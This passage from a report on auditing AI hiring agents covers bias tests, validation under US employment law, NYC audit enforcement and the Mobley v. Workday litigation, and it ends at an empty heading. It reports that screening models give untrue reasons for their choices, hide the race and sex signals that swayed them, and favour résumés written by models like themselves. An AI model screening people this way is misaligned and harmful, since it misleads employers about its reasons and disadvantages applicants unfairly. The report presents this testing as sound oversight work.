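A new model version, a change to the shared instructions, a new tool or a new family of jobs should each trigger a full new test. A test on warehouse supervisors is poor evidence about accountants, because the criteria and the applicants are both different. For a manager's small edit, rerunning the stored past applications is usually enough.

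Between tests, the employer can calculate impact ratios every month for each job and step. If it tests a single ratio each month at the 5 per cent level, an unbiased agent has a 46 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year. Raising the z threshold from 1.96 to about 2.9 lowers that chance to about 5 per cent. According to HCAMag's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Sarah Bana, one of the researchers on the pymetrics study, advises employers to make reports for each position a condition of the vendor's contract. She also suggests advancing a small random sample of the people the software would reject, to see how they perform.

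A problem may take a long time to show up in monthly figures from real applicants. The employer can notice a changed model sooner by running a small fixed set of matched résumés every week and recording which model version responds. If results worsen for real applicants but stay the same for the fixed set, the cause is more likely to be a different pool of applicants or a neutral criterion such as career gaps. Rerunning the affected applications under the previous configuration will help distinguish these causes.

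## Showing that the agent's criteria are job-related and looking for fairer alternatives

Ortiz's instructions produced an impact ratio of 0.60 for women, so the company has to show that unbroken recent employment matters for the job of warehouse supervisor. If it succeeds, the rejected woman can still propose a less discriminatory alternative. Both arguments depend on how well the agent picks supervisors, which selection rates don't measure.

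### Three kinds of validation

The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion would accept almost any plausible business reason. The Uniform Guidelines call for validation and recognise three kinds. The Office of Legal Counsel quotes their definitions.

Criterion-related validation uses data to show that a procedure predicts important parts of job performance. The company could record the agent's rating of every supervisor it hires and, a year later, compare the ratings with late orders, injuries and staff turnover on those supervisors' shifts. Under the Guidelines, the correlation should generally be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

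Content validation shows that the procedure itself represents important aspects of the job, as a typing test usually does for typists. A hiring agent could similarly ask every applicant for the warehouse job to redraw a shift rota after two people call in sick. The Guidelines do not accept content validation for inferences about traits such as leadership or judgement, so it would not cover an agent that concludes from a résumé that the applicant "shows leadership".

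Construct validation is for procedures that measure an underlying characteristic. The pymetrics games, for example, were supposed to measure planning ability, among other things. An employer relying on them would need evidence that they do and that planning ability matters for success in the job. An employer whose agent rates "resilience" from a cover letter needs the same two kinds of evidence, and few employers have either.

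A vendor's reputation or sales material does not count as evidence of validity under the Guidelines. If the EEOC repeals its interpretive rules, the repeal would not affect other agencies' use of the Guidelines, according to the EEOC's summary of the plan, quoted by National Law Review.

### Validating criteria that change with every vacancy

Criterion-related validation needs many hires under one procedure. Suppose the agent's ratings have a correlation of 0.3 with later performance, which is respectable for a hiring procedure. If the company hired people from the whole range of ratings, it would need about 85 hires for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the correlation. But the company hires the highest-rated applicants. If ratings follow a normal distribution and it hires only from the top quarter, the people it hires have similar ratings, so the correlation among them falls to about 0.15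 and the company needs about 335 hires. An agent that writes new criteria for each vacancy may use a set of criteria for only one hire, which is too few to validate that set this way.

The company could instead validate the whole configuration, including the step where the agent writes its criteria, and pool hires from similar jobs. This is reasonable if the agent writes much the same criteria each time, which the company can check by giving it one job advertisement 20 times and comparing the lists. If only three of the 20 lists include unbroken employment, the pooled evidence is mostly about applicants the agent never judged on that criterion.

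A written rubric makes it much easier to show that the agent's criteria are job-related. Experienced supervisors could list the job's main tasks, agree on what in an application would show that someone can do them, and set the points for each item. The agent then scores every applicant against the same list, and the company can use the same evidence for every vacancy of that type. Under the Guidelines, an employer whose unscored procedure has adverse impact should remove the impact, turn the procedure into a formal scored one, or justify it some other way. A rubric can still include a bad criterion, though. If the supervisors award points for unbroken employment, the rubric will disadvantage women just as Ortiz's instructions did.

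Tracking the performance of hires is worthwhile under any of these approaches, but it cannot show on its own whether the agent rejected better people. Advancing a small random sample of the applicants the agent would reject, as Sarah Bana suggests, helps with this and also widens the range of ratings. The performance measure also needs checking, because managers may give women lower appraisals for the same work. An agent that accurately predicts those appraisals would look valid but repeat their bias.

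### Checking the agent's stated reasons

An agent usually explains its choices, but those explanations are weak evidence by themselves that its criteria are job-related. In Karvonen and Marks's experiments, one model never mentioned the signals of race and sex that had changed its decisions.

The employer can test the agent's stated reason for rejecting applicants by changing the résumé detail it refers to. Suppose the agent rejected 100 applicants and wrote that they had not led a team. When the employer reruns the agent on the unchanged résumés, it advances 6 of them. When the employer adds a line about leading a team to each résumé, the agent advances 35, so the added line made the difference for about 29. The employer should also run both versions for 100 applicants whom the agent rejected for some other stated reason. If the added line advances about 29 more of those applicants too,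 it helps both groups equally, and the agent's notes do not identify which applicants were rejected for not having led a team.

Evidence that supervisors need leadership experience is no defence in court if the agent actually rejected people for another reason.

### Whether models choose the better-qualified applicant

An employer can check, before hiring anyone, whether the agent prefers an applicant who plainly meets more of the advertised requirements. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test, built from 186 real job advertisements. For each job, a language model wrote a résumé that met all the required qualifications and none of the preferred ones. It then made weaker versions by removing one, two or three required qualifications, and stronger versions by adding preferred ones. Nine models compared the résumés in pairs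 and could choose either applicant or decline to choose.

The table shows, for five of the models, the share of pairs in which each chose the better applicant. The ranges show how that share varied depending on which of two models had written the résumés.

| Model | One qualification apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% |
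| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% |

Most errors were refusals to choose. The median model chose the weaker applicant in only 7 per cent of its errors, but Llama 3.1 8B did so in 65 per cent. A recruiter who wants ten names will not usually let the agent decline, so employers should test how it chooses when it cannot decline.

Castleman and colleagues also gave the models pairs of equally qualified résumés, made by rewording one résumé and adding different signals of race and sex. The models should have declined to choose, but most chose someone in more than 10 per cent of these pairs, and some gave untrue reasons, such as "better formatting" for résumés with similar formatting. A model can score well on this test by declining too often. With real résumés from an online forum, Llama 3.3 70B correctly declined in 98 per cent of equal pairs, but also declined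 in 57 per cent of the pairs in which one applicant was better.

When the models had to choose between equally qualified applicants, they generally chose White men least often, though GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. The models were on average 9 percentage points less accurate at picking the better applicant with the real résumés than with the invented ones, so the table probably overstates their accuracy.

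Castleman and colleagues use "criterion validity" to mean choosing the better applicant, as judged against the job advertisement. The Guidelines use the term differently, and the study had no data on job performance. If an advertisement asked for unbroken employment, a model would be scored as correct for preferring the applicant without a gap. A poor result is therefore good evidence that a model is unfit for screening, but a good result shows only that it can follow the advertisement, not that the advertisement asks for the right things.

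### Preferring résumés that a language model wrote

An agent may favour applicants who used particular software to write their applications, a criterion that no job advertisement mentions. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common and had several language models rewrite them. When used as evaluators, most of the models strongly favoured their own versions over the human ones, even after Xu and colleagues controlled for the quality of the content. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. The advantage was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting.

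When every applicant uses AI, the choice of model still matters, but less. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write cover letters for 500 candidate-job pairings, and nine of those models score the letters from 1 to 10. When the evaluators saw only the letter, the writing model moved the average score by up to about half a point. When they also saw the CV, the most favoured writing model gained only 0.12 points. By comparison, the gap between well-matched and moderately matched candidates, judged on CVs alone, averaged 2.25 points. In the worst pairing of writing models, about 1.8 of 25 well-matched candidates lost their place to weaker ones because of the model that wrote their letter. Letters from small models that run free on a laptop scored worst, so applicants who cannot pay for a subscription may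 be at a disadvantage.

No employer could show that this preference is job-related, but it may rarely produce adverse impact by itself. Suppose 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women use the favoured model, and the agent advances 48 per cent of its users and 30 per cent of everyone else, a gap at the top of Xu and colleagues' range. The agent then advances 40.8 per cent of men and 37.2 per cent of women, a ratio of 0.91. Neither study measured whether men and women, or racial groups, use different writing tools. Employers still have a reason to remove the preference, because it makes them lose qualified people.

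### Separating qualifications from proxies

*PopResume* estimates how much of a disparity comes from the qualifications that the employer wants and how much from details that merely stand in for sex or race. It follows three routes from an applicant's sex to the score:

- **Qualifications:** sex → education and years of experience → score
- **Proxies:** sex → name and state of residence → score
- **Direct:** sex → score, by any other route

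In a hypothetical example, women score 60 on average and men score 66. The analyst estimates what women would score if the system treated them as men but their qualifications and proxies stayed the same. If the estimate is 61, the direct effect is 1 point of the 6-point gap, and the other 5 points come from differences in qualifications and proxies.

Dividing those 5 points is harder, because the effect of a qualification can depend on the name above it. Suppose that giving the women men's typical qualifications first raises the score from 61 to 64, and giving them men's names and addresses afterwards raises it to 66. In the opposite order, the names and addresses raise it from 61 to 62, and the qualifications from 62 to 66. *PopResume* averages the two orders:

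qualifications = (3 + 4) ÷ 2 = 3.5 points

proxies = (2 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1.5 points

This calculation needs résumés in which sex, education, experience and names are correlated as they are in real life, so matched résumés are unsuitable. The developers used US population surveys and name records to generate 60,884 résumés for five occupations. They had language models and models that read images score the résumés from 0 to 100, and analysed 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and protected trait (sex or race).

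Both qualifications and proxies contributed significantly in 53 of the 120 cases. The gap came from qualifications alone in six cases and from proxies alone in another six. Direct and indirect effects also nearly cancelled each other out in six cases, so comparing average scores would have revealed neither. Adding a photograph noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons.

In 49 of the 80 cases where the résumés did not state the protected trait, *PopResume* still found a direct effect. It concludes that the models inferred the trait from details such as names, but the analysis is supposed to count the influence of names as a proxy effect. Since a model can respond only to what the résumé contains, the direct effect probably reflects details that the analysis grouped too coarsely, such as individual first names. For an employer, the direct and proxy effects are best read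 together as the part of the gap that the listed qualifications do not explain.

A gap that comes from differences in qualifications can also be unlawful. The method counts all education and experience as job-related, whereas Title VII requires the employer to prove that they are. If a woman has two years' less experience because she cared for a child, the method attributes the points she loses to qualifications, even if nobody has shown that those two years matter. The method is most useful for deciding what to examine next. If proxies such as names and addresses account for most of the gap, the company can hide them from the agent. If experience accounts for most of it, the company has to validate the weight the agent gives to experience.

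### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

Less discriminatory alternatives are easier to test with an agent than with a written exam, where the company might have to commission a new exam. The company can reword one of the agent's instructions in a minute and rerun last year's applications overnight. It can also try another model, different rubric weights, or a lower cut-off that lets more men and women through to interview.

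Research on fixed scoring models suggests that a search for fairer alternatives will often succeed. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Emily Black, John Logan Koepke and colleagues (2024) observe that developers can usually build many models that predict about equally well but make different mistakes, and so affect groups differently. They argue that a company that has never looked for a fairer model cannot credibly call its disparity necessary, and that the law should require companies to look instead of leaving the search to plaintiffs.

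Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas (2025) are more cautious in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* A model can look fairer and equally accurate on the data used in the search, then turn out to be no fairer or less accurate with new applicants. They conclude that a purely numerical definition will not work and that courts need a standard of reasonableness. The problem is worse for agents because the search is easy. Somebody who tries 50 wordings of an agent's instructions and keeps the one with the best ratio has probably picked one that was partly lucky, so that wording needs to be tested again on applications not used in the search.

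Studies of résumé screening describe some possible alternatives. Castleman and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better software engineer in 97 per cent of pairs and GPT-5 in 94 per cent, but GPT-5 treated equally qualified groups more evenly, so an employer could reasonably prefer either model. Xu and colleagues reduced models' preference for their own writing over human writing by 17 to 63 per cent, either by telling the model to ignore where a résumé came from or by having smaller models vote with it. The instruction is very easy to add, but the vote may make screening less accurate, since some small models were poor at recognising the better applicant in Castleman and colleagues' test.

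Results can also reverse between settings. Of the nine evaluators Pagan and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most sensitive to which model had done the writing when it saw only the cover letter, and the least sensitive when it also saw the CV. An employer that chose a model based on its results in one setting and then used it in the other would have chosen badly.

### Two sets of instructions compared

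Suppose the company wants to replace Ortiz's instructions with a version that asks for evidence of having run a shift instead of unbroken employment. To measure accuracy, two experienced warehouse managers read all 400 of last year's applications with the names removed and mark the applicants they consider qualified. The agent then advances 102 people under each set of instructions.

| | Ortiz's instructions | Alternative |
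|---|---|---|
| Men advanced | 75 of 250 (30%) | 66 of 250 (26.4%) |
| Women advanced | 27 of 150 (18%) | 36 of 150 (24%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Qualified, of the 102 advanced | 71 (69.6%) | 69 (67.6%) |

The alternative clearly has less adverse impact, but it is uncertain whether it is equally effective. Suppose the same 70 people advance under both sets of instructions. The results then differ only in the 32 people who advance only under Ortiz's instructions, of whom 20 are qualified, and the 32 who advance only under the alternative, of whom 18 are. With so few people, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in the share of advanced applicants who are qualified runs from 9.5 percentage points lower under the alternative to 5.6 points higher. Narrowing it to 3 points either side would take about 2,500 applications.

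The outcome of the case could depend on how a court treats this uncertainty. Under the Guidelines, an employer should use the procedure with less adverse impact when two are "substantially equally valid", and a rejected woman could argue that procedures differing by two people in 102 meet that standard. She would probably lose under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading, because the alternative's effectiveness is open to debate.

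The same figures also weaken the company's defence at the previous step, where it has to show that unbroken employment is job-related. Its only evidence is a gain of two qualified people, which could easily be due to chance. If the court insists on real evidence of business necessity, the company may lose before the court considers alternatives. Both sides would also have to argue about the managers' judgements, which are only a proxy for job performance.

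An employer that searches for alternatives creates records that a plaintiff may obtain. If the employer finds a fairer set of instructions for the agent but keeps using the original, the plaintiff can cite the fairer set as her alternative. That risk is a poor reason not to search, because her own expert can run the same comparison once the employer has handed over its files.

### *Ricci* and the ban on adjusting scores

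In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, 25 of New Haven's 43 white candidates for lieutenant passed the exam, compared with 6 of the 19 Black candidates, a pass-rate ratio of 0.54. The Supreme Court accepted that this disparity was enough to start a disparate-impact claim. But the city could have lost such a claim only if the exam was not job-related or if the city had refused an equally valid alternative, and the city had no strong evidence of either. It therefore could not lawfully throw out the results because of race.

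One proposed alternative, much like reweighting a rubric, was to change the exam's weights from 60 per cent written and 40 per cent oral to 30 and 70. This would have brought Black candidates into consideration for promotion. The Court found no evidence that the new weights would work equally well for choosing officers, and added that changing them after seeing the results could itself have been unlawful. But it said that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

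The Court had in mind Title VII's ban on adjusting test scores or cut-offs by race or sex, which Congress added in 1991 in response to "race norming". Under that practice, the US Employment Service reported applicants' aptitude scores as percentiles within their own racial group. If an agent scores applicants out of 100 against a rubric, those scores look like test results. It is less clear whether a paragraph of notes would count as one, but giving one sex an advantage in an unscored process would usually be disparate treatment anyway.

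| Change to the agent | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Dropping a criterion that does not predict performance, for future vacancies | Low |
| Lowering the cut-off for everyone in future vacancies | Low |
| Hiding names and addresses from the agent | Low |
| Choosing between equally accurate configurations because one has a better ratio | Disputed |
| Discarding a finished shortlist because it has too few women | High without strong evidence that keeping it would make the employer liable |
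| Telling the agent to pick five men and five women | Very high |
| Adding points for one group or giving it a lower cut-off | Forbidden for test scores |

Technical fixes need the same scrutiny. Karvonen and Marks's method edits the model so that signals of race and sex have less effect on its decisions about all applicants. This is easier to defend than raising the scores of only the women whose result would change if they were men. Raising those scores may correct a real wrong, but the employer would be changing individual results because of sex.

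### The dispute over choosing a model for its impact ratio

Legal scholars agree that an employer may not add points for race or sex, but they disagree about whether it may use those traits to decide which model to build or keep. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Joshua Kroll and colleagues (2017) read *Ricci* as a warning against correcting an algorithm after its results are known, and advised developers to build fairness in from the start. Pauline Kim (2017) replied in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that *Ricci* is narrower, because the city took away the results of a particular exam that the firefighters had already studied for and taken. In her view, an employer that audits its software and changes it for future applicants does not take anything away from anyone.

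In *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, Jason Bent (2020) considered a stronger intervention, in which developers use race during training to make a model's results more equal. Bent thought this would probably count as disparate treatment, but that private employers might defend it as voluntary affirmative action, which the Supreme Court allowed within limits in 1979 and 1987. In *Race-Aware Algorithms*, Kim (2022) argued that many such steps are not disparate treatment and so need no special defence.

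The Office of Legal Counsel disagrees with Kim and holds that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance. On that view, the company could not lawfully choose an alternative for its better ratio by race, even for future applicants and even if it selected people equally well. The Office also suggests that later decisions may have undermined the two affirmative action cases, which makes Bent's defence riskier than it was in 2020.

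Kim's reading fits *Ricci* better, since the Court expressly allowed employers to consider race when designing a test. It also fits Title VII, which makes an employer liable for refusing a less discriminatory alternative, because an employer can identify such an alternative only by comparing the groups' results. The Office supports its broader rule partly with a dissent by Justice Alito, but the present Court may well be sympathetic to that rule. For the company, dropping the employment-gap instruction because it has no evidence that gaps predict poor supervision is safer than dropping it to reach 0.80, although the agent would select the same people either way.

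## What audits, agencies and lawsuits have achieved so far

The public record consists of the audits that New York City requires, a federal settlement over hiring software and a few private lawsuits. When an employer tests its agent and rewrites an instruction without disclosing it, that change doesn't appear in the record. No court seems to have decided whether an AI hiring tool caused unlawful adverse impact. *Mobley v. Workday*, the suit closest to such a ruling, has a hearing in March 2027 on whether thousands of applicants can pursue it together.

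### Few employers in New York post audits

For *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the audit summaries and candidate notices that Local Law 144 requires. The investigators found audit summaries at 18 employers, under 5 per cent, and notices at 13.

Some of the 95 per cent of employers that posted nothing may have been complying with the law. An employer that posts nothing may have no covered software, may have concluded that its recruiters give the software's ranking of applicants too little weight for the law to apply, or may be ignoring the law. An outsider cannot tell which, because an employer that considers itself exempt does not have to say so or explain why. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

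The same discretion limits what readers can learn from the published audits. Suppose 200 employers use screening software, and an audit would find an impact ratio below 0.8 at 60 of them. If 5 per cent of those 60 employers publish an audit, and 20 per cent of the other 140 do, 31 audits are published and 3 of them show a low ratio. That is about 10 per cent, although the true share is 30 per cent. Nobody has measured the real publication rates. But an employer can commission an audit, read the ratios and only then take legal advice on whether the law covers its tool, so bad results are probably less likely to be published. The 116 audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected therefore can't show how common disparities are among the city's employers.

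A recruiter who receives ten names from an agent, with a persuasive paragraph on each, may believe she gave the agent's ranking no special weight. The employer could check this by comparing her choices with the ranking, but the law does not require it to.

### What auditors can get access to

Lara Groves, Jacob Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024), a study of the people who carry out these audits. They found that lobbying had narrowed the law's definition of a covered tool until most companies considered their tools exempt. Auditors also struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) cites the study for these last two problems and describes them as frequent in audits of algorithms generally.

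The city's rules do little to help an auditor who meets resistance. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), they leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The law also allows an audit to omit some historical data, such as data from particular periods, if the omission is disclosed.

Leaving a period out of an audit mainly reduces the number of applicants counted if the scoring model is fixed, but for an agent it could remove a configuration. An employer that rewrote its agent's instructions in May could leave out the earlier months and publish accurate figures for the new version that omit the applicants the old version rejected. Disclosing the dates would help only readers who knew what had changed in May.

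An auditor can also meet the law's minimum without seeing the agent's instructions, since calculating impact ratios takes only a list of outcomes and applicants' groups. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* describes ITACA_144, software that the auditing firm Eticas built to automate the city's requirements. Automation should make audits cheaper and the arithmetic more reliable, but it doesn't show whether the outcomes came from one configuration of the agent or several.

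### The State Comptroller's audit of the city

The New York State Comptroller audited how DCWP enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

DCWP found one problem in a sample of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors found 17 in the same sample, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's account of the audit. Some of the 17 may not be violations, for the reasons Wright and colleagues give, but the gap suggests that the city missed problems that outsiders could find.

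DCWP had received only two complaints, but this is weak evidence that employers were complying, because applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know exists. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the blog 100percentbronx (2025), DCWP had particular trouble spotting non-compliance where employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. People who did try to complain might not have got through, since staff correctly routed only three of the auditors' 12 test calls.

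DCWP promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Consultants, law firms and vendors, all of whom sell services to worried employers, then predicted much stricter enforcement in 2026. No fine under the law seems to have become public since. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) puts the penalties at up to $1,500 per violation for each day. A year without an audit could in theory cost an employer more than half a million dollars, but the chance of being caught is very small.

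To find a manager who uploads résumés to a general assistant from a personal account, DCWP would have to ask employers how they produced their shortlists and request the records, even where nobody has complained. Better complaint handling will not reveal this kind of use.

### The EEOC and iTutorGroup

The EEOC's best-known case about hiring software ended in 2023. iTutorGroup hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. According to the agency's complaint, its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. An applicant discovered the rule by submitting two applications that were identical except for the date of birth. The company rejected the application with the earlier date of birth and offered an interview in response to the other. The EEOC said the software had rejected more than 200 qualified people. iTutorGroup paid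 $365,000 to settle and denied wrongdoing.

This settlement shows very little about adverse impact, though news reports often describe it as the first over AI bias in hiring. An explicit age cutoff is disparate treatment, so the EEOC did not need selection rates or a validation study to challenge it. The same law would apply to a manager who told an agent to ignore anyone over 55, but it would be much harder to use if the manager asked for "digital natives" and left the agent to interpret the term.

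The applicant's method is more useful than the legal result. Her matched-résumé test needed only two résumés because the rule had no exceptions.

The EEOC's main contribution on adverse impact was a 2024 brief supporting Mobley in the lawsuit against Workday. The brief relied on agency guidance about testing algorithms for adverse impact, which the agency later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The agency has stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims, so private plaintiffs now have to build these cases themselves.

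### Mobley v. Workday: suing the vendor

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to companies that used its recruiting platform. His résumé shows a 1995 degree from Morehouse College, from which software could infer his race and approximate age. One company rejected him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

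Workday argued that it sells software and is neither an employer nor an employment agency. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected most of that defence in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*. Federal discrimination statutes count "any agent" of an employer as an employer. Lin reasoned that a company acts as an agent when employers hand over to it a traditional function such as rejecting applicants, whether people or software carry it out.

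At the hearing, Lin described a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges and doesn't tell its customers. Workday's lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor could not be liable either, nobody would be. Lin would not extend liability to the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applicants by birth date and discard the older ones, because that maker takes no part in choosing whom to hire.

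This reasoning clearly covers a company that sells a recruiting agent, since its product reads applications and recommends people. It is less clear whether it covers the maker of a general assistant. When a manager uploads 400 résumés and asks for ten names, the assistant does much more than a spreadsheet would. But the manager's employer may never have agreed to delegate hiring to anyone, and the maker's terms may forbid it.

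Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because such agencies find workers for employers and Mobley had found the jobs himself. A vendor whose AI agent searches for candidates would have more trouble using this defense. Lin left open whether applicants can bring disparate-impact claims against employment agencies.

Lin also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them. She let the disparate-impact claims proceed, since Mobley only had to allege facts that made a disparity plausible at this stage. She compared his record to that of a hundred similar applicants all rejected by one employer.

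If each application has a 2 per cent chance of leading to an offer, a person who makes 100 independent applications has a 13 per cent chance of getting no offers, even without discrimination. If each application has a 7.6 per cent chance, the probability of getting no offers falls to about 1 in 2,700. The higher figure is the number of offers per application across Workday's whole platform in 2024, based on figures that the plaintiffs took from a Workday witness, as reported in Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Using this platform-wide rate is generous to Mobley, because the right rate for him depends on the jobs he wanted and how well he fitted them. A hundred rejections can justify letting a plaintiff look at the data, but they can't replace selection rates by group as evidence of adverse impact.

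### The age-discrimination collective

Four more applicants over 40 joined Mobley's lawsuit, and in May 2025 Lin let them invite others to join. She explained why in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). Under federal age discrimination law, people sue together in a collective action, which each person must choose to join. For their other claims, the plaintiffs later sought a class action, which can bind everyone who fits its description unless they opt out.

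The collective covers applicants since September 2020 who were aged 40 or over and whom Workday's AI "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" but did not recommend. The employer must have seen the result, or the software must have rejected the applicant automatically. Workday objected that it makes no recommendations, but Lin pointed to Candidate Skills Match, a feature that compares a résumé with a job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". An applicant labeled "low" could count as someone Workday had declined to recommend. She left the parties to discuss whether a "fair" label also counts.

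Workday also argued that the group was too large and varied, because employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period and the group's members had different qualifications and success rates. Lin answered that widespread discrimination would naturally affect many people, and that they would all share the harm of having to compete on unequal terms. Even an unqualified applicant can suffer that harm, at least when asking the court to stop a practice, but claims for money might depend on each person's qualifications.

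At the preliminary stage, the Ninth Circuit appeals court requires little more than a plausible claim that the applicants in a collective are similar. If the claim succeeds, the only direct result is that applicants receive a notice. The defendant can ask the judge to break up the collective once both sides have exchanged evidence. More than 15,000 people had joined the collective by November 2026.

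The order matters for testing because it addresses who can get the data. Workday's contracts bar it from viewing applicants' confidential information except under a court order. The company admitted that it could see which customers had switched on AI features and, with a customer's consent, what label an applicant had received. Lin expected graduation years and work histories to substitute for age where employers had not recorded it. The vendor of a hiring agent might have much less to hand over if nobody stored the agent's instructions and notes.

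### The 2026 rulings

In March 2026 Lin ruled again that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the age statute. Workday had argued that Congress's failed attempt to amend the law to cover applicants implied that the law did not already cover them. Lin replied that the Supreme Court had rejected similar arguments, according to HR Dive. She dismissed some California claims and one plaintiff's disability claim, but allowed the plaintiffs to revise their complaint. The employment lawyer Bussing summed up the order's effect as "not much, carry on" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, while some commentators treated the order as a turning point.

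On 22 June, Lin let the revised California claims proceed. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that she accepted the claims were sufficiently connected to the state because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools there. If other judges agree, applicants outside California may be able to use its law against the many vendors based there, which would partly make up for the federal retreat.

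Workday then asked to appeal the age ruling to the Ninth Circuit immediately. Lin refused because she found that a mid-case appeal would not move the case forward, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported in July. Two other federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, have held that applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute. If the Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court eventually agrees, the collective will lose its claim even if the figures show adverse impact. Age law also gives defendants an easier defence than business necessity, since they need only show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

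### Whether one tool with many customers is one practice

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Workday filed two responses on 10 November, both summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). One opposes the classes, which Workday says would "sweep in millions of applicants" to hundreds of employers over six years. The other asks Lin to break up the age collective. She will hear both on 9 March 2027.

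The plaintiffs need to identify a practice that everyone in the group faced, and they point to Workday's AI recommendation system. They say it learns from employers' existing workforces and so reproduces old biases, which Workday disputes. Lin accepted in 2024 that the screening tools might differ between customers and still share a "common component" that discriminates. In the 2025 order she added that a single policy can affect some divisions of an organisation more than others. She cited a suit against the retailer Costco, in which another judge allowed nationwide statistics on promotions even though some regions showed no sign of discrimination.

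Workday answers that no single system exists. The plaintiffs challenge three features: Candidate Skills Match; Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a vacancy; and Fetch, which points recruiters to past applicants. Two companies built them and trained them on different data. Each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them, and its recruiters decide whom to reject. Workday concludes that a court would have to judge job by job whether it had acted as an employer's agent. It also says that for most of the 15,000 people in the collective, there is "no evidence" that its AI scored them.

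Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), from a law firm that defends employers, criticizes the court for mostly referring to an "AI recommendation system" without defining it. The criticism is partly fair. The 2025 order specifies what must have happened to an applicant but does not explain why a résumé matcher and a tool that revives old applications should count as one system. Candidate Skills Match alone could much more plausibly count as a single practice, provided it compares skills the same way for every customer. Lin could divide the case by feature, though each group would then need evidence that its members encountered that feature.

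Workday points out that, in the plaintiffs' own statements, applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Comparing selection rates between the two groups would be a good way to look for causation, but the statements list only failures. Most applications fail at any employer, so such a list will look much the same with or without a biased tool.

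Suppose employers without the feature advance 20 per cent of younger applicants and 19 per cent of older ones, while employers with it advance 20 and 14 per cent. The impact ratios are 0.95 and 0.70, and the feature is a likely cause. Yet at both sets of employers, at least four-fifths of older applicants would report rejection or silence. If the ratio were 0.70 at both, Workday would have a strong defence. Employers that switch the feature on may also differ in other ways, so comparing each employer's results before and after the switch would be better still.

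Nobody in the case seems to have produced these figures for age. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data did not include it, and declined to give an opinion on what caused any disparity. If that is right, it is a serious weakness in a collective limited to age claims. However, Workday's filings are advocacy, and Bot Mutiny did not review the plaintiffs' motion.

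The dispute would be harder to resolve for hiring agents. If a vendor puts the same standing instructions into every customer's agent, those instructions are something like Lin's common component, and plaintiffs could test them directly. But when customers write all the instructions themselves, their agents have little in common except the language model, whose bias can change with each customer's instructions.

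In October 2026, Connecticut barred employers by law from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to Mills. Without such a law, employers might try to blame the software, just as Workday points to its customers.

### Harper, Kistler and the absence of agents

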